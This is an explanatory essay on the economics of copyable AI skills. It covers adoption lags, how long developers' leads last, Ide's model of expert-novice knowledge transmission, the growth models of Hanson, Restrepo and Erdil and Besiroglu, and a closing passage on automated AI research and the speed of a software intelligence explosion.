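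Effects on profit and productivity are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows twelve economic series that should move if AI were causing explosive growth. In mid-2026 it rated seven as neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity, and three as mild evidence of takeoff. The two it rated as strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets. Both had been rising for decades, so we can infer little from them about recent AI.

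Large gains in particular workplaces are compatible with these modest totals. Suppose that the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily all became 15 per cent more productive, as the support agents did, and that nobody else gained anything. Output per hour across the economy would rise by 2.4 per cent. Over the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, that is 0.6 per cent a year, which normal variation in productivity growth could easily hide.

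The customer-support company shows where some of the delay comes from. Copying the software cost little, but each agent had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, alongside their other duties. The company had also capped the number of agents it would pay for. Even so, the share of a typical team with access rose from 5 to 70 per cent between October 2020 and January 2021. Habits took longer to change. Agents who had been there more than a year were at first less willing than newcomers to follow the software's suggestions, and took about five months to catch up.

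### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects the argument that such delays mean AI will transform the economy slowly however good it becomes. He calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse that lets AI's supporters avoid admitting that current models lack the abilities most jobs require. His example is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model for this would be easy. Patel replies that nobody will build a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory, and that human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

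Patel argues that if AI could learn as people do, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. A new AI worker could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and receive the skills its other AI workers had gained. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but they would already know how well a copy of a proven model works. Patel also quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy at once, and that human-like AI could do whatever they do.

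The comparison with immigrants is good, but it suggests that copied skills could spread quickly in some jobs and slowly in others. A programmer who moves abroad may start work within a week, while institutional barriers may mean that even a highly skilled surgeon needs years to get a licence in the new country.

Patel also cites AI companies' revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he reasons that firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. That gap has narrowed a great deal. Li and Bye's projected growth path implies revenue of around $200 billion a year at the end of 2026, within about two orders of magnitude of those wages. Rapid revenue growth as models improve fits Patel's view, but revenue would also grow rapidly if firms were slowly learning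 to use the AI they already had.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to determine how fast AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve very quickly, but they think organisations will take decades to make the necessary changes to their procedures, rules and division of responsibility. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill or ruin people. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, could gather experience on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

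Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes a position between these two. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he described models' capabilities as growing on a fast exponential, and their spread through the economy as growing on another that lags behind the first. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. A lone programmer can start using a coding agent right away, while a large company must first put it through legal, security and purchasing reviews.

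Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a missing capability. Suppose a model handles 95 per cent of insurance claims correctly and an insurer won't let it work unsupervised. Patel would call the remaining 5 per cent a missing capability. Narayanan and Kapoor would say the insurer needs to find out which claims the model gets wrong and decide who pays for the errors. A better model would help with finding the errors and might help with deciding who pays, but the insurer would still need a contract that settles who is liable.

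The three views make different predictions. If firms keep gaining more from an unchanged two-year-old model as they reorganise, adoption lags are real. If use rises only when a better model comes out, Patel is probably right about what was missing. A second test is to compare places where the work is similar but the rules differ, such as the same paperwork in a start-up and in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that the hospital will stay well behind even when the start-up has handed the work over entirely. If capability is the problem, neither will have handed it all over. A third test is whether new firms built around AI, which have no old procedures to change, outcompete established ones. If they don't, old procedures are unlikely to be what holds AI back.

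Evidence of this kind is still thin. AI use is highest among computing firms, but programming is both the work AI does best and an occupation with few licences or legal barriers, so every side can cite this as support. Epoch AI's test in November 2026, in which no model met its standard for an employee, supports Patel's view of the present, but it didn't measure how quickly firms would adopt a model that passed. The customer-support rollout, in which access spread in three months and habits changed in five, looks most like Amodei's picture. But it involved a simple tool at one company, and nobody had to redesign a job to use it.

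### How long a developer's lead lasts

Skills also have to spread between AI developers. If only one company's models have a skill, that company can decide who uses it and at what price.

Such leads have become short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both estimates rely on tests, and a model can match another on tests but do worse on unusual work. Both estimates also exclude unreleased models.

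For most firms these lags hardly matter. A company that needs two years to reorganise its claims department loses little by using a model three months behind the best. Short leads matter more to the developers. To recover a training cost of $1 billion before rivals catch up, a developer has to earn $2.7 million a day beyond its running costs if its lead lasts a year, and $11 million a day if it lasts three months. In practice the developer has more time, because customers don't all leave on the day a rival catches up.

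Distillation is one way to catch up. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, but distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal. According to Reuters, an American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

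Patel thinks something keeps cancelling out any developer's advantage, perhaps staff changing employers, rumours and reverse engineering. He expects the same to happen with continual learning. One company will make some progress, and the others will work out roughly how from its product and soon copy the idea. He also doubts that the company with the most copies at work would pull away from its rivals, because the first thousand copies in a job learn far more than the next thousand.

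Developers can keep a skill scarce by keeping the weights on their own servers, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning so that rivals learn less from its answers, blocking customers who seem to be collecting training data, or selling access only under licence. In Romer's terms, these measures make a nonrival good excludable. They slow the spread of the skill, but they also protect the revenue that funds the next one. Benhabib and colleagues' work on licensing suggests that too little protection can reduce growth, as can too much.

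### Who trains the next experts?

The spread of copied skills may make it harder for people to learn skills from one another. People learn much of their tacit knowledge by doing junior work beside someone more experienced, and junior work is often the easiest for AI to take over. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) works out how this could affect growth.

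In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs N routine tasks done. Machines do I of them, and novices do the rest. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Because every expert who produces anything trains more than one novice, the skills of the best multiply from one generation to the next, while the least skilled experts find no novices at all. In the long run output grows each period by the factor

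1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where N − I is the number of novices per expert and θ measures how many exceptionally skilled people there are to learn from. As in Lucas and Moll's model, growth lasts only because the supply of better skills never runs out.

Now machines learn to do a further Δ tasks. Output rises at once, because machines do these tasks better than novices and because the novices who are no longer needed allow some weaker experts to start producing. But the top experts now train fewer novices each. More of the next generation learns from mediocre experts, so the best methods spread more slowly. Output compared with what it would have been t periods after the change is

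(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(−(1−θ)) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt)

where m and h are the productivity of machines and novices. The first two factors are the immediate gains, and the third is the growing loss.

Ide's illustration uses N = 2.7, I = 1, Δ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. Output jumps by 68 per cent at first, but the gain shrinks to 41 per cent after one period and 19 per cent after two, and is gone after three. The discount rate in the example suggests periods of about ten years, so the economy would be better off for about three decades and worse off from then on. Ide uses these numbers to show the mechanism, not as a forecast.

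Nobody loses a job in this example, and every novice still finds an expert to work for, but on average a worse one. Ide assumes that novices can't pay the best experts to take them on, because they have no savings and no bank will lend against skills that it can neither verify nor repossess. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The top experts therefore ignore part of what their teaching is worth to later generations, and automation can leave society worse off overall if society cares enough about the future.

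The result reverses if automation lets the best experts take on much more work. In the illustration, automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. If a leading lawyer could use the time AI saved to supervise 42 per cent more cases, he or she would train as many novices as before. With a larger increase, the best methods would spread faster. In the model, new technology that creates more work for novices also raises growth.

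Ide thinks the early evidence points towards displacement. He cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged, and another that found a 16 per cent relative decline in early-career jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. The cause is still disputed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates rose in 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared. The studies also don't follow young workers to their next jobs, so they can't show whether more of them now learn from weaker mentors, as the model requires.

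The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes the mentor. The support agents who kept their speed during outages seem to have learned from software that had learned from their best colleagues. If this also works in law or medicine, a novice in a mediocre firm could pick up some of what the best practitioners know. But the software needs good practitioners to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed its suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. They saw no sign that this was making the assistant worse, but they warn that later versions may be less able to solve new problems if the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own.

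## Growth models in which skilled labour can be copied

In Ide's model, the supply of skill depends on how many novices each expert trains. Once machines can do the experts' work, it depends on how many machines people build. Growth models of such an economy differ in their predictions. In Robin Hanson's model, growth jumps to a much higher steady rate. In Pascual Restrepo's, the economy grows at the same rate as computing power, and in Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's, growth keeps accelerating.

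All of these models describe an economy in which AI can do more or less any job, so they are not forecasts for the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

### Hanson: workers at the price of a computer

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that Trammell and Korinek date to 2001, makes a small change to a standard growth model. Output is

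Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The change is to write L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is computers able to replace them. A machine worker costs the same as any other computer. Hanson's later cost rule adds a share of the training cost to the price of each copy, but here hardware is the whole price.

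When computers are expensive, a machine worker would earn less than it costs, so nobody builds one. Once computers become cheap enough, machine workers earn enough to cover their cost, and investors build them until another would earn no more than an ordinary computer.

To find the growth rate, let g be the growth of output, a the growth of technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Investors want a steady return, so they expand other capital in line with output, at rate g. They also keep the total value of computers in line with output. Because each computer gets cheaper, the number of computers grows faster, at g + p. Before anyone builds machine workers, this gives

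g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p), so g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Afterwards, labour grows at g + p as well, and human workers soon make up a negligible part of it:

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson chooses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, which he considers conservative. He assumes that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35. The first formula gives 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and the second gives 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year.

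| Hanson's economy | Growth a year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| The same, but human-only jobs keep a 5% share | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices stay constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

The third row allows for services that people want only from other people, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. Labour's exponent then falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Growth is about a third slower than it would be with an exponent of zero, but still seven times the old rate.

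The last row is calculated from Hanson's formula, not taken from his paper. With constant computer prices, growth would have been 2.9 per cent before machine workers and 4.3 per cent after. Being able to build workers therefore adds only about 1.5 percentage points by itself. Most of the jump to 45 per cent comes from computer prices that halve every two years and now apply to more than a quarter of the economy's inputs, up from a fiftieth.

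AI has recently become cheaper much faster than that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In Hanson's formula, even a fivefold fall would make output grow about sevenfold each year. No economy could build factories at that speed, and the formula gives this result only because Hanson assumes that new capital of every kind is ready immediately.

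His other assumptions, by contrast, slow growth. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. If each exponent were a fifth larger, and technology improved more slowly to keep the starting growth rate the same, output would double in less than six months after the change.

Human wages rise with output per person until machine workers appear. They then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years in the main example. People may still get richer if they own a constant share of the capital, since the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months and their earnings go to the owners of capital. If some jobs are still done only by people, wages can keep rising.

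In another version of Hanson's model, machines take over one kind of job after another. Suppose that people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all kinds of jobs to three-quarters in four years. Hanson cited his earlier projection, based on long-run economic history, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened, though he had called the projection very uncertain.

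### How learning curves remove steady growth

So far, technology improves and computers get cheaper at fixed rates, whatever the economy does. Hanson's variant replaces both rates with learning curves. Technology rises with the total output produced so far, raised to the power φ, and the price of computers falls with the total number built, raised to the power ψ. In steady growth a = φg and p = ψ(g + p), so the number of computers grows at g / (1 − ψ). The growth rate becomes

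g = α̃n / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

where α̃ is the exponent that still belongs to human labour and γ̃ the exponent that belongs to computers of both kinds. Hanson sets φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, which reproduce the old growth rate and the halving of computer prices every two years.

If machines take over a small share of human work, so that labour's exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the time for output to double drops from 16 years to 13 months. With fixed rates of progress, the same change would have shortened it only to 14 years. If the exponent falls to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative, and the model has no steady growth rate because growth keeps accelerating.

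The model is so sensitive because 1 / (1 − ψ) is large, about 9. Suppose the economy spends 1 per cent more on computers. Makers gain experience, and the price falls by 0.89 per cent. The same spending then buys 0.89 per cent more computers, which brings more experience and a further price fall of about 0.79 per cent, and so on. The rounds add up to roughly 9 per cent more computers. Before machine workers appear, the denominator of the fraction is about 0.09. Moving 0.01 from labour's exponent to the computers' subtracts 9 × 0.01, which reduces it to about zero.

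A ψ of 0.89 means that each doubling of production cuts the price of computers by 46 per cent. That is a learning curve with a slope of 54 per cent, slightly steeper than any of the more than 100 that Lapré reports. On an 80 per cent curve, ψ would be 0.32 and the multiplier about 1.5. Labour's 0.25 could then fall by about 0.16 before steady growth disappeared. The model would still break down if machines did everything, but the first small step towards that would not be enough to break it.

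Hanson's value is so high because he attributes the whole fall in computer prices to production experience. Factory studies give reason to doubt this, since engineers' deliberate research also lowers costs while output accumulates. His variant is better evidence that growth models are highly sensitive to learning curves than that growth would explode after machines took over 1 per cent of output. Hanson treats the variant as an aside and bases his conclusions on the fixed rates.

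### Restrepo: people as a form of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines the long run, assuming that AI can do every kind of work with enough compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. "Compute" here includes the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical work. Some jobs may take so much compute that automating them isn't worthwhile.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without an unlimited rise in its price, which he thinks may be true of crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

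The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/r

where L is the human work on the task, Q is the compute assigned to it, and r is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Output depends on the amounts of all kinds of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

Suppose for simplicity that all work is a bottleneck. If people did some of it alone, the economy would pile up more and more of everything else while that work stood still. It would pay to move some compute across, so eventually machines do at least part of every task. At that point, a person who does one unit of a task frees r units of compute for use elsewhere. We can therefore count people as compute and add them to the pool. If the pool doubles and the economy divides it in the same proportions as before, every kind of work doubles, and so does output. Output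 must then be proportional to the pool:

Y = A × (total compute + the sum of r × L over all tasks)

where A is the output from one unit of compute in its best use. In most growth models, more machines make each worker more productive, because the two multiply each other. In Restrepo's economy they only add up.

Suppose each unit of output takes one hour of planning and one hour of repairs. Machines need 2 units of compute to do an hour of planning and 8 to do an hour of repairs, so machines alone need 10 units of compute per unit of output. The economy has 1,000 units of compute and ten people who each work for an hour. All ten should do repairs, because each then saves 8 units of compute rather than 2. Output is (1,000 + 80) / 10 = 108. If compute doubles, output rises to 208. The ten people add 8 units of output in both cases, but their share of the total falls from 7.4 to 3.8 per cent.

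Each person earns 0.8 units of output, because the same repairs would take 8 units of compute, which could produce 0.8 units elsewhere. Employers would use compute if they had to pay more, and one who paid less would lose the worker to a competitor, since the worker would still be cheaper than the compute. More compute doesn't raise this wage, because an hour of repairs still takes the same number of units. Wages can't keep rising in supplementary work either. People may keep those jobs to themselves, but only because they do them for less than the compute would cost.

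Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn more in this economy than in one without any automation. In the example, if machines could do neither task, five people would plan, five would repair, and each would earn half a unit. But his result doesn't cover a start from partial automation. If machines could plan but not repair, ten people's repairs would hold output at ten. Planning compute would be so plentiful that it earned nothing, and each person would receive a full unit. When machines then learn to repair, output rises more than tenfold and the wage falls from 1 to 0.8. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, raise this objection in general terms: today's economy is already partly automated, and they doubt that workers would gain from the rest of the journey. (Neil Thompson of MIT is not the Thompson who studied the Liberty ships.)

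Whether wages reach their final level gradually or suddenly depends on what is scarce during the transition. If AI already has the skills but compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, people move gradually to the others, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks some skill, the people who have it may earn a large premium until a developer releases a model that can do their work, and then their wages drop at once. This second path is a real possibility when skills can be copied, because every copy gains the new skill in the same release.

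The labour share reaches zero only in the very long run. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for one human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, computers would match human brains 9 to 17 years after the date of the 10^21 estimate. Better software would shorten that time, because each task would need less compute than a brain uses.

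### Why Restrepo finds no singularity

Once machines contribute to every task, output grows at the same rate as compute. If compute keeps growing by 30 per cent a year, so does output.

Restrepo then lets AI do scientific work, which raises the output from each unit of compute. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and d measures how quickly. The growth of output becomes

g = (growth of compute) × (1 + 1/d).

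Trammell and Korinek report an economy-wide estimate that corresponds to a d of about 3. At that value, output would grow by 40 per cent a year if compute grew by 30 per cent. This is much faster than growth without automated science, but the rate is still constant. Restrepo concludes that growth could explode only if compute did too.

Restrepo's steady growth depends on his assumption that compute grows at a given rate however rich the economy becomes, which rules out an explosion in compute. Suppose instead that the economy spends a fixed fraction s of its output on new compute, at a constant price. With output equal to A times compute, compute grows at the constant rate s × A. If automated science also keeps raising A, the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating both production and research then gives hyperbolic growth, the kind whose formula reaches infinity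 on a finite date, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Whether a growth model can leave out compute depends on how hard it is to produce more of it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing as it has, and they urge economists to model its production. They show that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in the decade to 2003 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018, though the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. Algorithms have limits too, and if neither algorithms nor hardware improve, more compute requires proportionally more spending.

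*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes such a supply side. Compute there uses up ordinary output, and each further unit costs more than the last:

X = κ × p^η

where X is the amount of compute, p is its price, κ is the scale of the infrastructure and η measures how strongly supply responds to price. If η is 1, doubling the amount of compute makes its total cost four times as high. Combine this with Restrepo's linear output, and firms stop adding compute when one more unit costs as much as it produces. Output then stops growing until somebody expands the infrastructure or improves the technology. The same production function can thus give stagnation, steady growth or an explosion, depending on how the economy gets its compute.

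Thompson and colleagues also object to constant returns to scale. Doubling compute and labour won't double output if the economy runs short of some material that neither can replace. Restrepo's function also combines what firms produce with what consumers value, and people who get richer don't want twice as much of everything. They shift towards things like healthcare and education, and some goods are valuable only because others lack them. Thompson and colleagues think Restrepo assumes more than he needs to about AI's abilities. AI need not match people at every task, as long as the tasks it can do are enough for output to grow without limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that more AI workers add to output only if people can check their work, and that unchecked work can look valuable while it damages the firm's capital.

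### Train once, run many copies

In Hanson's and Restrepo's models, more compute means more machine workers of a given quality. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu add that more compute can make every worker better. Let T be the compute used to train a model, I the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) the output. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions.

- Running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
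- A developer can cut training compute by a factor of x and keep output the same by raising running compute by a factor of x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

The second assumption holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T. Training compute then becomes 1, and

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c).

By the first assumption, the right-hand side is g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

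If a developer doubles both its running compute, I, and its training compute, T, then T^c rises by a factor of 2^c and output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c). Suppose that c = 1 and a developer uses 10^26 operations for training and another 10^26 for running the model. If it doubles only the running compute, it can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If it also doubles the training compute, each copy does twice as much with the same running compute, so output quadruples.

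The size of c is uncertain. It is the same number as m in *GATE*, for which the evidence suggested a value between about 1 and 2. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied techniques such as shrinking a trained model or having it reason step by step. They concluded that a technique can usually cut training or inference compute tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. For simplicity, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* treats the two factors as equal, which makes c equal to 1.

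MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models on a test of hard science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger model reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, so c is close to 1.2, and doubling all compute would raise output 4.6-fold.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect less from newer training methods. From charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, he estimates that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as using 100 times as much to run the model. That makes c one half, so doubling both kinds of compute would multiply output by 2.8. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on one axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns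 since. Any value of c above zero gives increasing returns, so the dispute is about how strong they are.

### An economy of chips that build chips

To see what this does to growth, Erdil and Besiroglu imagine an economy whose only capital is computer chips and whose only product is more chips. It has K chips, devotes a fraction q of them to training and uses the rest to run AI workers, who build chips:

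dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c and dT/dt = q × K.

Each time the number of chips doubles, accumulated training roughly doubles too, which raises the growth rate of K by a factor of about 2^c. Growth therefore accelerates. In their example, half of the chips do training, c is 1, and both K and T start at 1. Measuring time in years, the equations have the solution

T = tan(t/4 + π/4) and K = (T² + 1)/2.

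The first doubling of the stock of chips takes 1.05 years, the second 0.65, the third 0.43 and the fourth 0.30. The formula gives an infinite stock after 3.14 years. If developers froze the model at its starting quality and kept using half of the chips to build more chips, the stock would grow by a steady 50 per cent a year, doubling every 1.4 years. Copying a fixed skill gives exponential growth here, and the growth rate rises only if training keeps getting better.

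Erdil and Besiroglu call this a toy model and list its simplifying assumptions: chips never wear out, the economy reinvests everything, and output always rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. They also leave out prices, which would fall as AI produced more of the same thing, making the extra output less valuable.

The trade between training and running compute also tends to run out after a few factors of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this alone doesn't undo the result, because a developer can expand both kinds of compute together and keep their ratio within bounds. But the trade must eventually fail. If c is 1, every doubling of training compute halves the compute needed for each piece of output, and that can't continue forever because producing a word of original text takes at least about one operation. For every task, there must be a point beyond which more training makes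 no useful difference. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns to last for a limited number of doublings of compute, but they don't say how many.

### What copying contributes to each result

The clearest effect of copying is the factor 2^c. If each AI worker needed separate training, as people do, doubling both training and running compute would give the economy twice as many workers, each trained as well as before, and output would only double. With shared training, each worker benefits from the whole doubled training run. In the chip-building economy, separate training would also remove the acceleration. Training per worker would settle at a fixed level, so the stock of chips would grow at a constant rate.

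Copying is less visible in Hanson's model, but it is the reason the price of a machine worker includes only hardware. If we add a fixed training cost for each machine, the price of a machine worker can't fall below that cost, however cheap hardware gets. With Hanson's other numbers, growth would then be about 7 per cent a year instead of 45. Fast growth in his model therefore requires both cheap copying and falling computer prices. If computer prices stayed constant, growth would be 4.3 per cent even with free copying.

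Hanson tries an intermediate version that treats software as capital, with each job needing its own supply, as if copies were not free. He reports that his results still hold, and they do, because firms in this version can substitute hardware for software. But growth would be slower. If software made up half the cost of a machine worker, the growth rate would be roughly 26 per cent.

Other results do not depend on cheap copying. In Trammell and Korinek's review, robots that build robots produce fast growth even if they never get better or cheaper, as long as they replace labour well and the economy keeps investing in them. Today, labour limits output because it doesn't accumulate as capital does. That limit disappears if investors can buy labour like any other capital. Restrepo's linear output doesn't depend on cheap copying either. It would hold even if each machine took as long to train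 as a surgeon, provided that people could afford to build and train more of them.

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where a robot able to do any human job is possible but expensive. As capital accumulates, wages rise until the robot is worth buying, even if its price never falls. If capital earns a third of income, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the robot's price. A $1 million robot would pay for itself once there was more than $500,000 of capital per worker. Cheap copying lowers the robot's price, so it becomes worth buying sooner.

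Their review also helps to explain why the models disagree about growth and wages.

| | Hanson, main model | Restrepo | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where more compute comes from | Investment, at prices that fall at a fixed rate | Grows at a given rate | AI workers build it |
| Effect of more training | Not modelled | Not modelled | Improves every copy |
| Long-run growth | About ten times faster, then constant | Constant, set by compute | Accelerating |
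| Human wages | Fall with computer prices | Settle at the cost of replacing a worker | Not modelled |
| Closest case in Trammell and Korinek | Automated production with a scarce natural resource | Automated production without one | Automated production and improving technology |

Hanson's diminishing returns work like a fixed supply of land. Trammell and Korinek show that if land earns 5 per cent of income, full automation makes the steady growth rate 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. Growth then rises more than tenfold without exploding, and wages fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Without the fixed supply of land, wages stagnate instead, as they do in Restrepo's model. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on natural resources is unlikely to bind soon, because resources earn less than 5 per cent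 of income and that share is not clearly rising.

None of the three models includes AI research that improves AI's own algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The three models also leave out what copies might gain by pooling their knowledge, beyond sharing one training run.

Trammell discussed that possible gain in an interview with Epoch AI. Anson Ho, the interviewer, asked whether the economy would grow more if the human population were ten times larger or if all people could share their tacit knowledge. Trammell expected more growth from the larger population. He said ten times as many people with the same tastes would produce about ten times as much, and he would be very surprised if a "mind melding" effect were bigger. As a rough guide, he compared one lawyer or banker working 80 hours a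 week with two working 40 hours each. The two would have to explain things to each other, while the one has all the knowledge in one head. Lawyers and bankers who work 80 hours earn more than twice as much as they would for 40, but not more than four times as much. Ho replied that sharing among everyone in the economy might be worth far more than sharing between two people. Trammell accepted that the gain might be somewhat larger, but he doubted that most people need most of what others know to do their own jobs.

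## Copies doing AI research and the speed of takeoff

Copies of a trained model can also do research on AI itself. Suppose a developer trains the first model that can do the work of its best AI researchers. The developer can run as many copies as its chips allow and have them improve the software, meaning everything in an AI system except the hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which better AI expands the effective research workforce and that workforce builds still better AI.

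If this loop is strong enough, it causes a software intelligence explosion, the main way copying could make takeoff fast. Such an explosion requires no new chips, unlike the increasing returns that Erdil and Besiroglu derive from training a model only once.

### From one automated researcher to a million

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could then have used them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. They also estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people did research on AI software, the vast majority of whom were not working on the most advanced systems.

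One copy may do much less research than one human researcher. The first AI able to do all AI research might have to reason for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this ratio to fall quickly. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that automated researchers could cut the doubling time to a month or two, making progress three to six times as fast.

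The number of automated researchers jumps only once. After all the developer's chips are busy, it can grow further only if the developer gets more chips or each copy needs less computation.

### How research becomes progress

Economists usually describe research with the equation

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is between zero and one and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because many of them try the same things. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, the growth rate of technology has halved by the time technology is four times as advanced.

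If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the quality of software doubles the research those chips can do, then R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Eth and Davidson express this condition using r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Here r equals λ/β, and an explosion requires it to be above one.

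They illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If instead the second doubling takes three papers and each later one takes 50% more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

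The table shows the first five doublings for three values of r if the first takes a month.

| Returns to research, r | Days for each doubling | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30 each time | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Even when r is 0.7 and progress "fizzles", software improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to how much leading systems have recently improved each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

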